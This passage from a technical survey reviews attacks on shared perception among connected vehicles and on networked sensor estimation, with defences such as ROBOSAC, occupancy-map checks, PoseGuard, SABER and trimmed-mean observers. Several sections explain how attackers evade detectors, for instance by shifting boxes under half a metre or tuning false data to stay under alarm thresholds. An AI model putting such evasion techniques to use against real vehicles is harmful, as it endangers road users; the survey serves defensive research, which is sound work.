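The format of the shared data matters most when an attacker tries to remove an object. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, inserted a false car in 98.7% of simulated scenarios when vehicles shared bounding boxes, but removed a real one in only 0.3%, because leaving a car off the attacker's list does not delete it from the other vehicles' lists. When vehicles share points or features, the detection network combines all the data before detecting objects, so one sender's data can outweigh another's.

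One existing test for false data in shared point clouds looks for lasers that appear to pass through solid objects. It caught 77.7% of the false point clouds, with a 3.9% false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack so that fewer than 30% of the false points required a laser to pass through a surface. Detection fell to 63.8% and false alarms rose to 14.7%, while the attack remained almost as successful. When none of the false points required this, the test performed close to chance and the attack still worked over 70% of the time.

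### Small changes to shared features

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) published the first attack on shared features in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*. The attacker changes each number in its own feature map by at most 0.1, choosing the changes that cause the most detection errors. It knows the whole network and, in the strongest version, sees every other vehicle's current features.

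The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when real objects are missed or nonexistent ones are reported. One vehicle in each attacked group is the attacker.

| Vehicles | No attack | Attack | Median, no attack | Median, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

Each additional honest vehicle reduces the attack's effect. Replacing the mean inside the network with a median reduces it further, though the score under attack stays very low with two vehicles, where there is no honest majority. The median lowers an honest team's score by only two or three points here, far less than in grid coverage, probably because vehicles at the same junction see many of the same objects.

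Training the network under attack worked better still, raising the score under attack from 52.3 to 90.0 with four vehicles. The same network scored 75.3 against three cooperating attackers, while one trained against three attackers scored 88.5. Like the training method of Yuan and colleagues, this protects against small changes, but an attacker could exceed the limit of 0.1.

An attacker without access to the neural network did much less damage. Tu and colleagues let this attacker intercept messages and train a substitute network to produce similar ones, but the resulting attack lowered the two-vehicle score only to 72.5. All these results come from simulated views built from real lidar recordings.

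The attack is also conspicuous. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced it, it created an average of 56 false objects per frame, some of them off the road. It succeeded at a location chosen in advance only 14–22% of the time.

### Inserting or removing a chosen car

Zhang and colleagues designed attacks that affect one chosen place. The attacker controls a vehicle with valid credentials, so encryption and signatures do not stop the attack. The attacker has its own current scan and everything the other vehicles sent in earlier frames, but their data for the frame under attack arrives too late to use. It therefore prepares the false data from the previous frame and moves it along with the target. To attack shared features, the attacker also needs the detection network, and its own vehicle runs a copy.

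To insert a fake car into shared points, the attacker calculates where each of its lasers would hit the car and replaces the real points with the calculated ones. Removing a real car is harder because honest vehicles still send points from it. Replacing the attacker's own points with bare ground worked only about 5% of the time. Covering the car with an odd shape that the detector does not recognise worked far better. To attack shared features, the attacker starts from an altered scan and slightly adjusts the features around the target in every frame.

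| Format | Insert, simulation | Remove, simulation | Insert, real recordings | Remove, real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 86.0% | 87.3% | 87% | 79% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% | 92% | 95% |
| Objects | 98.7% | 0.3% | – | – |

The simulated figures are percentages of 300 scenarios, each with three to five connected vehicles. An insertion counts as successful if a detected box overlaps the target area at all, which is a generous standard. Another table in the paper gives 93.0% for removal from shared features.

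The real recordings come from three lidar-equipped cars on a closed test site and cover eight five-second scenarios. The figures are shares of frames. The researchers applied the attacks to the recordings afterwards, not to moving cars. In one replay, Baidu's driving software stopped for a car that did not exist. In another, it reported a collision with a car that the attack had removed.

An attacker with the other vehicles' data from a tenth of a second earlier was almost as dangerous as one that saw everything, because a street changes little in that time. When vehicles shared points, preparing the attack one frame early made no clear difference. When they shared features, it lowered successful insertions from 74.7% to 68.0% in a simpler version of the attack and left removals about the same.

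### Sampling teammates until the results agree

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, propose a defence called ROBOSAC, which uses the vehicle's own view as its reference:

1. The vehicle detects objects from its own data alone.
2. It picks *s* teammates at random and detects objects again from the combined data.
3. It matches the two sets of boxes and measures their overlap.
4. If the sets are similar enough, it uses the combined result. Otherwise it draws another group.
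5. After *N* failed attempts, it relies on its own data.

If a share *η* of the teammates are attackers, Li and colleagues give the probability of drawing at least one clean group as

$$p = 1-\big[1-(1-\eta)^s\big]^N$$

With 20% attackers and groups of three, the formula gives a 99% chance of finding a group without attackers within seven attempts. However, it assumes that each group member is drawn independently from an unlimited pool of teammates. With five teammates, one of them an attacker, only one of the five possible groups of four has no attacker. The formula gives a 99% chance of success within nine attempts, but the true probability is 1 − 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or 87%. The success rate in the experiments was 89%.

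The attacker in these tests knows the network and has access to the victim's view. In one simulated scene with six vehicles, one of them an attacker, average precision was 39.7 without a defence, 63.5 when the victim worked alone and 77.3 with the ROBOSAC defence. It would have been 78.0 with three teammates known to be honest. Training against one kind of attack gave a score similar to ROBOSAC's against that kind, but only 43.2 against another, where ROBOSAC scored 74.5.

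The weakness is in step 3. Suppose the vehicle sees 19 cars and the group's result contains the same 19 plus one more. The two sets agree equally well whether the extra car is invented or is real but hidden from the vehicle, so a threshold loose enough to accept one real hidden car also accepts one invented car. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle attack could get past their defence, though they knew of none in 2023.

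In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ROBOSAC against attacks on one to three objects. ROBOSAC rejected the attacker in 1.6–5.7% of cases and honest vehicles in 1.6–4.0%, so it was little better than chance at telling them apart.

### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that looks for contradictions at particular places instead of measuring overall agreement. Each vehicle labels each area of the road around it as *occupied* if its lidar hits an object there, *free* if it hits only the ground, and *unknown* if the area is hidden or more than about 50 metres away. It sends this map, about 10 kilobytes, to the other vehicles along with the objects' speeds. The receiver uses the speeds to adjust all the maps to the same moment, then makes two checks.

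It first compares the maps with each other. An area is in conflict if vehicle *i* marks it occupied and vehicle *j* marks it free:

$$\varepsilon_{occ} = \bigcup_{i,j} S_O^{(i)} \cap S_F^{(j)}$$

*S<sub>O</sub>* and *S<sub>F</sub>* are the occupied and free areas. The receiver merges the maps, treating areas where they conflict as unknown unless its own sensors cover them. It then compares the merged map with the objects detected from the shared data. A car detected on free road suggests an insertion, and an occupied area with no detected object suggests a removal. The receiver ignores small mismatches because positions and timing are never exact.

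In simulation, this method caught 81–84% of the targeted attacks with 2.0–5.6% false alarms, although the paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5%. On the real recordings, it detected 85.3% of anomalies with 2.6% false alarms, on average 1.5 seconds before the collision or braking. False alarms were about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians, who are small enough to resemble an ordinary mismatch.

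An attacker that knows about the maps can send a false one that matches its false data. The simulated tests allow for this. The false map passes the first check but not the second, because maps from honest vehicles still contradict the false object. The attacker can instead mark many areas wrongly, so that most of the merged map becomes unknown. The receiver then falls back on its own map, which lowers detection of all false objects from 80–85% to 70–78%, and of all missing objects from 38–43% to 24–29%. These figures include ordinary perception errors, many of which are too far away for the maps to cover.

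### Moving a car by half a metre

An attacker can evade the maps more effectively by making smaller changes. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that shifts the bounding box of a real car by up to half a metre per frame. The false box still covers most of the car, so the area in conflict stays below the alarm threshold. Over several frames, the victim's tracking software registers a sideways drift and predicts that the car will enter the victim's lane.

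The attacker again knows the detection network but not the other vehicles' current data. It changes about 50 of some 140,000 locations in the feature map, too few to affect checks that compare whole maps. With thresholds that allow 5% false alarms, the occupancy maps detected 47–73% of simulated shifts between half a metre and two metres, but only 4.6% of shifts under half a metre. ROBOSAC detected no more than 5%, the rate expected from random flagging.

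In a driving simulator, the attack made the victim brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. Shifting a stopped car's reported position out of the victim's lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao also propose PoseGuard, a defence that compares the vehicles' features only around objects that affect driving. It caught 96–99% of the larger shifts in simulation and 80.5% on real-world data. In driving scenarios with shifts of at most half a metre, it caught 58–84% in simulation and about half on real-world data.

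PoseGuard succeeds largely because the attacker multiplies its feature values, usually by two or three, to outweigh honest vehicles, and PoseGuard detects the unusually large numbers. An attacker that knew this could leave its values at normal size. Depending on the network, the attack without amplification still moved the car accurately in 42–68% of tests, compared with 75–94% for the full attack, while PoseGuard's detection rate fell to 9–15%. The authors call this a trade-off for the attacker, but the attacker appears to gain more than it loses.

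### Trust built up over many frames

A receiver can also remember who was right before. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, keep a trust score for every vehicle and every reported object. Each score is a *Beta distribution*, which in its simplest form counts evidence for (*α*) and against (*β*) and has the mean *α*/(*α* + *β*). A central computer repeats these steps in every frame:

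1. Move each score slightly back towards its starting value, because an honest vehicle may since have been hacked.
2. Use each vehicle's lidar to work out which objects it should be able to see.
3. Raise an object's trust when a vehicle reports it, and lower it when a vehicle that should see it does not. Trusted vehicles count for more.
4. Raise a vehicle's trust when it reports trusted objects, and lower it when it reports distrusted objects or misses trusted ones.

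The last two steps use the same update:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \sum c\,v, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \sum \omega\, c\,(1-v)$$

For each comparison, *v* is the degree of agreement, between 0 and 1, and *c* is the confidence in it. The factor *ω* exceeds 1 for clear disagreements, so trust in a vehicle falls faster than it rises. The computer then reduces the influence of distrusted vehicles and flags distrusted objects. At simulated junctions, the method removed 94% of the tracking error that attacks had added, and it identified compromised vehicles with nearly 90% accuracy.

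When each vehicle has a single trust score, an attacker can keep its score high by sending mostly true reports. Suppose a vehicle reports 19 cars correctly and invents one in each of ten frames. Starting from *α* = *β* = 1 and counting every comparison equally, its trust is 191/202, or about 0.95. Observing the vehicle for longer does not lower the score, because its true reports accumulate 19 times as fast as its false ones.

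Liu and colleagues propose a defence, SABER, that adds a separate score for each suspicious pairing of a vehicle and an object. In the example, the score for the invented car would be 1/12, or about 0.08, and SABER caps trust in the vehicle at its lowest such score. To avoid penalising ordinary mistakes, SABER adds a score only when errors about one nearby object persist. It judges the disputed object using only the other vehicles' reports, so the suspected vehicle cannot support its own claim.

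The table shows the results of their tests on shared features, in which an attack like that of Zhang and colleagues targets a single object for ten frames. Each cell gives the share of attackers flagged, then the share of honest vehicles flagged. The LUCIA defence scores vehicles by how much their whole feature maps differ.

| Defence | Removed object | Inserted object |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 3.9% / 3.5% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
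| LUCIA | 30.0% / 27.7% | 27.1% / 27.4% |
| MATE | 94.7% / 26.0% | 34.3% / 20.7% |
| SABER | 85.9% / 1.3% | 87.6% / 1.4% |

MATE detects slightly more removals but also labels a quarter of the honest vehicles as untrustworthy, so the team would lose much of its shared view. LUCIA does well only against an attack that disturbs the whole feature map, where it flagged 90.9% of attackers and 3.3% of honest vehicles.

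The method needs to exclude the accused vehicle's own reports to work well. When Liu and colleagues included them in a test with shared objects, detection at the same threshold fell from 90.3% to 5.5% for removals and from 100% to 0% for insertions. Adjusting the threshold restored detection but caused more false alarms than the full method.

An attacker that knows how SABER works could lie for only a frame or two, or switch targets before the evidence against it builds up. Liu and colleagues do not promise that SABER will detect either. Such brief lies may also do less harm, since one tracker they cite drops a car only after 60 consecutive missed detections, or two seconds. Shifting a car's reported position by half a metre looks more dangerous. SABER treats two boxes as the same car if their shared area is at least 30% of their combined area, and the shifted box would easily meet that threshold.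 The false report would probably count as agreement and raise the trust assigned to the attacker.

### When only one neighbour can see

All these defences need a second view of the disputed place. A car waiting to turn left across a lane hidden by a parked truck has no second view if only one neighbour can see the lane.

| Neighbour's report | Trusting it when it is false | Ignoring it when it is true |
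|---|---|---|
| The lane is clear | The car turns into oncoming traffic | The car waits for nothing |
| A car is coming | The car waits for nothing | The car may turn into oncoming traffic |

The car could obey warnings and ignore reassurances. This prevents the collisions in the table, but it gives up half the benefit of the neighbour's view and lets a lying neighbour stop the car at any time. If the car is moving at speed, a false warning can make it brake hard, which is itself dangerous.

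A trust score does not easily resolve this. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a car is coming and the neighbour's report is wrong with probability *q*. After a report that the lane is clear, the chance of an oncoming car is

$$\frac{0.3\,q}{0.3\,q + 0.7\,(1-q)}$$

If *q* is 10%, this is 4.5%, far too high to risk the turn. To bring it below one in a thousand, *q* must be below about 0.23%, which by the simple count above requires about 430 correct reports in a row from the neighbour. Ten visible cars at ten frames a second provide that many in under five seconds, but the receiver could check those reports. A liar can report the visible cars truthfully and lie only about the hidden lane, like the saboteur of Anand and Pappas that lies where a check is least likely.

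The occupancy maps do not help either if the attacker is the only vehicle that sees the lane, because no honest map contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues consider this rare, because in their simulations honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. But much of that area is road the victim can see for itself, and the remaining 4.4% may include the places where it most needs other vehicles' data.

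Two vehicles' reports are not enough to establish what is on the road if they disagree. If an honest vehicle reports an oncoming car and a malicious one marks the same stretch of road as free, the map check raises an alert but treats the road as unknown, so the false report cancels a true warning. In SABER, each vehicle's report is the evidence against the other's, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict can remain unresolved if the two vehicles have similar records. The proof that no algorithm can always settle a conflict between two sensors relies on the same symmetry.

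A third view would break the tie if at most one of the three is false. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest giving some agents high initial trust so that they can outweigh unknown ones. A well-protected roadside sensor could be one of these agents, though an attacker that compromised it would also be trusted. Otherwise the car has to edge forward until it can see the lane itself.

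## Sensors tracking a linear system

A third honest view can settle a dispute between two cars, but none of the vehicle defences comes with a proof that every receiver ends up with the right answer. Such a proof is possible when the agents know exactly how the state changes over time. Mitra and Sundaram (2018), in *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Observers for LTI Systems*, give one for linear time-invariant systems, in which the next state is always the same linear function of the current one:

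$$x[k+1] = A\,x[k], \qquad y_i[k] = C_i\,x[k]$$

Here *x*[*k*] is the list of numbers that describes the state at step *k*. Every agent knows the matrix *A*, which turns *x*[*k*] into the next state. Agent *i*'s sensors give the readings *y<sub>i</sub>*[*k*], and the matrix *C<sub>i</sub>* determines which parts or combinations of the state they measure. Some agents may measure nothing. Neither equation contains any noise.

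The adversaries are Byzantine and f-local, and they know *A*, the network and the algorithm. The honest agents know the limit *f* but not who the adversaries are. The goal is for every honest agent's estimate to converge to the true state whatever the adversaries send.

### Modes and sources

Suppose each of two tanks sends a tenth of its water to the other at each step. The total stays the same, and the difference between the two levels shrinks by a fifth. The total and the difference are the *modes* of this system, combinations that evolve independently. Each step multiplies a mode by its growth factor *λ*, an eigenvalue of *A*. Here *λ* is 1 for the total and 0.8 for the difference. In other systems a mode can be a small group of numbers, but the reasoning is much the same.

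A mode whose factor is below 1 in absolute value dies out, so if an agent always estimates it as zero, the error shrinks to zero. The agents only need to track the other modes, which here means the total.

A sensor on the first tank is enough to do that. If it reads 8 and then 7.6, the drop of 0.4 is a tenth of the difference between the tanks, so the second tank held 4 and the total is 12. A sensor that measures only the difference could not determine the total, because its readings would be the same if both tanks held 100 units more. An agent that can track a mode from its own readings is a *source* for that mode, and all other agents depend on messages to track it.

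### Two sources are not enough

In the simplest impossible case, which Mitra and Sundaram describe in their paper on time-varying networks, every agent can talk to every other but only two agents measure the state. One of the two may be lying. Suppose the state is a single number that doubles at each step, and consider two possible histories:

| | True state | Source 1 sends | Source 2 sends |
|---|---|---|---|
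| Source 2 is lying | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Source 1 is lying | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |

The other agents receive the same messages in both histories, so they must form the same estimates. After three steps the state is 0 in one history and 8 in the other. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 4 in one of them, and this minimum error doubles at every step.

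More links between the agents would not help, because the lying agent sends the same message to all the others. When the other agents compare their messages, they find only that they have all received the same two accounts.

The adversary can run the honest agents' algorithm unchanged on invented readings, and all its later replies will be consistent with those readings, so it doesn't need to be omniscient here. Tampering with an honest agent's sensor would have the same effect. For the same reason, adding randomness to the algorithm would not help.

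### Why there must be 2*f* + 1 sources

The argument also works with two groups of *f* sources, one reporting the first history and the other reporting the second. Since either group could consist entirely of liars, nobody else can tell which history is true. If each mode has its own growth factor, every mode that does not die out therefore needs at least 2*f* + 1 sources, which is three to withstand one liar and five to withstand two.

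This minimum applies to any algorithm, even if one computer collects all the readings. In a network, dishonest agents may also sit between the sources and everyone else. Suppose all information about a mode has to pass through a set of agents that splits into two halves, either of which could be dishonest. Mitra and Sundaram prove that no deterministic algorithm can then guarantee correct estimates, however many sources there are.

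In this case the liars do need their knowledge, because the false half has to send what honest agents in its place would have sent in the other history, including their responses to everyone else's messages. The liars know the algorithm, which is deterministic, so they can simulate the other history one step at a time and send the same messages.

One of their examples has ten agents and two modes. Three agents at one end of the network are sources for the first mode, three at the other end are sources for the second, and the four in the middle relay information. These four form two pairs, and no agent outside a pair has more than one neighbour in it. The f-local assumption with *f* = 1 therefore allows both agents in either pair to be adversaries, which makes the task impossible even though each mode has three sources. If the whole network could contain only one adversary, the theorem would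 not rule out a solution.

Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches*, contrast this with attacks that only alter sensor readings. In one setting with a constant state, agents with falsified readings still follow the algorithm, and a connected network is enough, as it is without an attack. Many separate routes are needed because agents may falsify what they pass on.

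### Local observers and trimmed averages

Each source tracks its mode with a *Luenberger observer*, a standard method that predicts the next state and corrects the prediction by the gap between the sensor's reading and the expected one. In Mitra and Sundaram's simulation, where the state doubles at each step and the sources measure it directly, the observer is

$$\hat x[k+1] = 2\,\hat x[k] + 1.5\,\big(y[k] - \hat x[k]\big)$$

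Subtracting the true next state, 2*x*[*k*], from both sides shows that the error is multiplied by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 at each step. A source ignores all messages about its own mode, so false messages cannot affect its estimate of that mode.

For each mode that an agent cannot track by itself, it repeats four steps:

1. It collects estimates of the mode from a fixed set of at least 2*f* + 1 neighbours.
2. It sorts them and discards the *f* largest and the *f* smallest.
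3. It takes a weighted average of the rest.
4. It multiplies the average by the mode's growth factor to get its estimate for the next step.

In symbols,

$$\hat z_i[k+1] = \lambda \sum_{l \in M_i[k]} w_{il}[k]\,\hat z_l[k]$$

where *ẑ<sub>l</sub>* is neighbour *l*'s estimate of the mode, *M<sub>i</sub>*[*k*] is the set of neighbours whose estimates remain after trimming, and the weights *w<sub>il</sub>* are non-negative and add up to 1.

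Suppose *f* = 1 and an agent has three neighbours. The state is now 10 and will be 20 at the next step. Two honest neighbours estimate the current state at 9.8 and 10.4, and the third lies.

| The liar sends | The agent keeps | Estimate for the next step | Estimate without trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| −60 | 9.8 | 19.6 | −26.5 |

Whatever the liar sends, the trimmed estimate stays between 19.6 and 20.8, which are twice the honest neighbours' estimates. With three neighbours, trimming leaves only the median, so the certificate for the median of five reports also applies here.

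The proof for any *f* has two cases. If the remaining estimates are all honest, their average lies within the honest range. If a false one remains, at most *f* − 1 of the discarded estimates can be false. The agent discarded *f* estimates at each end, so at least one discarded at each end was honest. Any false estimate that remains therefore lies between two honest ones, and the average still lies within the honest range.

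The agent does not need to identify which neighbours are lying. It may discard honest estimates and keep a false one, but any false estimate it keeps is no worse than some honest estimate. A neighbour gains nothing by staying silent, because the agent counts a missing estimate as zero and trims as usual.

### Accuracy spreads outward in layers

Trimming keeps the error within the range of the honest neighbours' errors, but the agent then multiplies it by *λ*. In the example, an honest error of 0.4 can become 0.8. The errors still vanish over time if the agents form layers. The sources are layer 0, and the honest neighbours from which each later agent takes estimates are all in earlier layers.

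An agent in layer 1 has at most *λ* times the error that the sources had one step before. Since the sources' errors shrink to zero, its error does too. The same argument applies to layer 2 and to each later layer. In the doubling example, the sources' errors halve at every step, so each layer's bound is four times that of the layer before it at any moment. An agent in layer 3 may have 64 times the sources' error, but its bound also halves at every step.

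This works only if information flows in one direction. If two agents outside layer 0 relied only on each other, each would double the other's error and both errors could grow forever. Pirani and colleagues point out that this restriction is unrelated to adversaries. Without it, an unstable mode could amplify even an honest mistake.

The agents can build the layers themselves. Each source sends a start signal to its neighbours. Every other agent waits until it has received the signal from 2*f* + 1 different neighbours. It then records those neighbours as the ones it will take estimates from, sends the signal on and ignores any later signals. A liar can send the signal too early, but at least *f* + 1 of the agent's recorded neighbours are honest, and these are all in earlier layers.

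Mitra and Sundaram simulated seven agents, three of them sources. One source always sent the false value 0.001, while the true state started at 0.5 and doubled at every step, reaching 512 after ten steps. When the other agents gave this source a fixed share of the weight, their errors grew without limit. With trimming, their errors went to zero. The proof covers every possible false message, but the simulation tests only this crude one.

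The guarantee can still hold when messages are missing or late. In Mitra and Sundaram's paper on time-varying networks, each agent stores the latest time-stamped estimate from each neighbour and brings it up to date before trimming. If the state doubles at each step, an estimate of 5 from two steps ago counts as 20. This works as long as every link in the layered network delivers a message at least once within some fixed number of steps.

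### Which networks have enough links

The condition for the layers to form is *strong r-robustness*, which cannot be established just by counting each agent's neighbours. A network is strongly *r*-robust for a given mode if every group of non-source agents contains at least one agent with *r* or more neighbours outside the group. The trimming algorithm requires *r* = 2*f* + 1. The following networks illustrate the condition for *f* = 1, so *r* = 3.

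| Sources | Links to the other agents | Strongly 3-robust? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 and 6 each receive from 1, 2 and 3; 7 receives from 4, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 receives from 1, 2 and 5; 5 receives from 2, 3 and 4 | No |
| 1, 2 | Everyone receives from everyone | No |

In the first network, any group that contains agent 4, 5 or 6 has a member with three sources outside the group. The only other possible group is agent 7 alone, which has three neighbours outside it. In the second network, agents 4 and 5 have three neighbours each, but they fail as a group because each has only two neighbours outside it, so each would wait forever for the other's start signal. The third network is the impossible example from above. Its non-source agents form a group whose members each have only two neighbours outside it, and adding more such agents does not change this.

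The second network also shows that the limit on adversaries can determine whether the task is possible. Under the f-local assumption, sources 1 and 3 could both be lying, because neither agent 4 nor agent 5 receives messages from both. Source 2 could equally be the liar, so no algorithm can resolve a disagreement between it and the other two. But if the whole network contains at most one adversary, agent 4 can get source 3's readings through agent 5 and compare them with what sources 1 and 2 send directly. At most one of these three sets of readings can be false, so an algorithm that forwards individual readings would work, although the trimming algorithm does not.

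Strong (2*f* + 1)-robustness is therefore necessary and sufficient for the trimming algorithm to work, provided that adversaries do not interfere while the layers are forming, but state estimation is sometimes possible without it. Mitra and Sundaram left open whether their impossibility theorem covers all the impossible cases. If adversaries may also attack the set-up, for instance by withholding the start signal, strong (3*f* + 1)-robustness is sufficient, because an agent with 3*f* + 1 suitable neighbours still receives the signal from 2*f* + 1 of them when *f* stay silent.

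A designer can check the condition quickly by simulating the spread of the start signal. The simulation marks the sources as active, then repeatedly activates every agent with at least *r* active neighbours. The network is strongly *r*-robust if every agent eventually becomes active. The related condition for agents that only have to agree with each other is coNP-complete to check, so it probably has no fast method. A designer can also add an agent without losing strong *r*-robustness if the new agent receives messages from *r* existing agents.

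Large random networks can meet the condition with few sources. For *r* = 3 and 10,000 agents linked at random, with about 50 neighbours each, the formula that Mitra and Sundaram use gives a threshold of about 27 randomly placed sources. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large networks. Three sources would be enough if every agent had far more than about 460 neighbours.

Pirani and colleagues describe a later method that relaxes the requirement of a constant state. Each agent keeps only the neighbours' estimates that most reduce a measure of its own error. This can work under weaker conditions on the network than trimming requires.

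### Trusted agents and different types of agent

Extra sensors and links are expensive. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues, 2020) shows that trusted agents and diversity can replace some of them. A *trusted* agent is one that the designer has protected well enough to assume that no adversary can take it over. Diversity means that agents have different hardware or software. The paper assumes that all the adversaries are of one type, since an attacker that finds a flaw in one type of device may be able to take over every device of that type but not the others.

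An agent then needs only one of three things in place of the original condition: 2*f* + 1 neighbours in earlier layers, one trusted neighbour, or neighbours of three different types. It chooses its rule accordingly:

1. If it has trusted neighbours, it averages their estimates and ignores everyone else's.
2. If it has none but has neighbours of at least three types, it sorts the estimates. Starting at each end, it discards estimates until it reaches one from a different type of agent than the most extreme one at that end. It averages the rest.
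3. Otherwise it discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest, as before.

The second rule can work even when a large majority of neighbours are dishonest. Suppose the true value is 10 and the receiver has six neighbours. Four dishonest neighbours of type A send 57, 58, 59 and 60, an honest one of type B sends 10.4, and an honest one of type C sends 9.8. The receiver discards the four type A estimates from the top and 9.8 from the bottom, stopping each time at 10.4, so it keeps only that estimate. If it had discarded just one estimate from each end, the remaining four would have averaged about 46.

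The proof is similar to the one for ordinary trimming. If the highest estimate is honest, no estimate the receiver keeps can exceed it. If it is false, the highest estimate the receiver keeps comes from another type of agent and must be honest, so no other kept estimate exceeds an honest one. The same argument applies to the lowest estimates. The rule needs no limit on the number of liars, as long as they are all of one type and receivers know each neighbour's true type. Impersonating one agent many times doesn't help an attacker either, because all the copies share that agent's type.

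A single trusted source would resolve the two-source example, since every agent could believe it. Their estimates would then depend on how well that source is protected, as with the roadside sensor in the vehicle case. Ordinary trimming with enough neighbours would still work if the adversary took over any one of them.

Mitra and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network can be made robust enough by protecting a given number of agents, or by assigning a given number of types. To choose which agents to protect, they suggest repeatedly picking the agent that would let the start signal reach the most new agents. They prove no general guarantee for this method and offer no comparable method for assigning types.

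### Noise leaves room for lies

These guarantees that errors shrink to zero all assume a system without noise. With noise, the sources' errors never disappear, so the honest estimates always differ somewhat and a liar can choose any value between them. Mitra and Sundaram state that the average squared error stays bounded under random noise when there are no adversaries, but they do not analyse noise and attacks together. They also warn that discarding honest estimates may make the agents more sensitive to noise.

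The range argument does extend to noise of limited size. Suppose the sources' errors never exceed *ε* and random disturbances move the mode by at most *w* per step. Once the sources' information has reached layer *q*, the error there is at most *E<sub>q</sub>*, where

$$E_0 = \varepsilon, \qquad E_q = \lambda E_{q-1} + w$$

With *ε* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.1, the error of an agent in layer 3 is at most about 1.0 if *λ* is 1.1 and at most 4.7 if *λ* is 2, whatever the adversary sends. These bounds are useful for slow-growing modes and few layers, but much less so when information about a fast-growing mode has to pass through many agents.

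Noise also makes false data harder to detect. Engineers usually track noisy linear systems with a *Kalman filter*, which works like the observer above but bases the size of its corrections on how noisy the readings are. A common alarm monitors the gap between each reading and the filter's prediction. This gap should be random with a known spread, so a run of unusually large gaps suggests an attack.

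False readings are hard to detect because the filter's predictions gradually adapt to them. Consider one agent tracking a number that shrinks by 10% per step, apart from random disturbances. Its filter corrects each prediction by half the gap between the reading and the prediction, and this gap normally has a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker adds 2 to every reading, the agent's estimate soon settles about 1.8 too high, more than three times its usual error of 0.5. The predictions rise too, so the average gap is only 0.36. An alarm that adds up the squared gaps over ten steps, with a false alarm rate of 5%, would go off about 9% of the time. If the tracked number did not shrink, the average gap would fall to zero and the alarm would eventually return to its normal rate.

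### An attack designed around the alarm

Choraria, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Design of false data injection attack on distributed process estimation*, extend this kind of attack to a network of *Kalman-consensus filters*. Each agent corrects its prediction with its own reading and also moves it towards its neighbours' predictions:

$$\hat x_k = \bar x_k + G_k\,(y_k - H_k \bar x_k) + C_k \sum_{j \in N_k} (\bar x_j - \bar x_k)$$

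In this formula, *x̄<sub>k</sub>* is agent *k*'s prediction, *y<sub>k</sub>* its reading, *H<sub>k</sub>* what its sensors measure and *N<sub>k</sub>* its set of neighbours. *G<sub>k</sub>* and *C<sub>k</sub>* set the size of the two corrections. The formula has no trimming, so an agent with false readings also pulls its neighbours' estimates in the wrong direction.

The attacker alters sensor readings, not messages, so the agents honestly pass on false estimates. It knows the system and noise models and sees every agent's current estimate, which makes it omniscient in one of the stronger senses. It wants to move all the estimates towards a target of its choice, as someone might who wanted to push every vehicle in a group in the same direction. But it must keep the probability that any agent's alarm goes off at a given step below a limit *α*. Each alarm uses the sum

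$$\sum_{t=\tau-J+1}^{\tau} z_k(t)^{\top}\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, z_k(t) \ge \eta$$

where *z<sub>k</sub>* is the gap between reading and prediction, *Σ<sub>k</sub>* its normal covariance, *J* the number of recent steps and *η* the threshold.

At every step, the attacker adds to each gap an offset that depends on how far the agent's estimate is from the target. It chooses the offsets to minimise the squared distance from the target plus a penalty for suspicious gaps. The attacker raises the penalty if the expected alarm rate is above the limit and lowers it if the rate is below. Choraria and colleagues also prove that adding random noise to the offsets does not help, a result they found counterintuitive.

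The simulations of the attack used six agents, arranged either in a hexagon with three links per agent or in a line. The table gives the results for the version in which the adversary solves for the best offsets at each step without seeing the alarms.

| Network | Alarm limit | Alarm rate, no attack | Alarm rate, attack | Deviation from target, no attack | Deviation from target, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
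| Hexagon | 20% | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.06 | 1.79 |
| Hexagon | 30% | 4.4% | 28.6% | 2.06 | 1.74 |
| Line | 25% | 4.7% | 23.5% | 2.05 | 1.29 |
| Line | 40% | 5.0% | 38.9% | 2.04 | 1.20 |

The attack reduced the deviation from the target by 13–16% in the hexagon and by 37–41% in the line. The two networks used different random systems, so this difference does not show that a line is more vulnerable. Raising the alarm limit to allow many more alarms increased the effect only slightly.

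The attack stays within its limit but makes alarms four to eight times as frequent. A single alarm proves little, but a defender who counted alarms over a longer period would soon notice the increase. The researchers did not test limits close to the normal alarm rate, where the attack would be much harder to notice and presumably weaker.

The attacker needed to know how the alarm works. A simpler attack that limited only the total size of the false data was ineffective at realistic alarm rates. Seeing the alarms as they went off made little difference, although the researchers had helped the attacker that couldn't see them by tuning its settings to bring its alarm rate close to the limit.

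These results do not contradict the guarantees for trimming, because the settings differ. In the simulations every agent can estimate the whole state from its own sensors, and the state does not grow over time. The attacker can also alter the readings of all six agents, which leaves no honest majority. If it could alter only one agent's readings, the trimming algorithm would confine the error to that agent, because every agent here would be a source and would ignore its neighbours. The agents would, however, lose the noise reduction that comes from combining estimates.

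### Other defences in noisy systems

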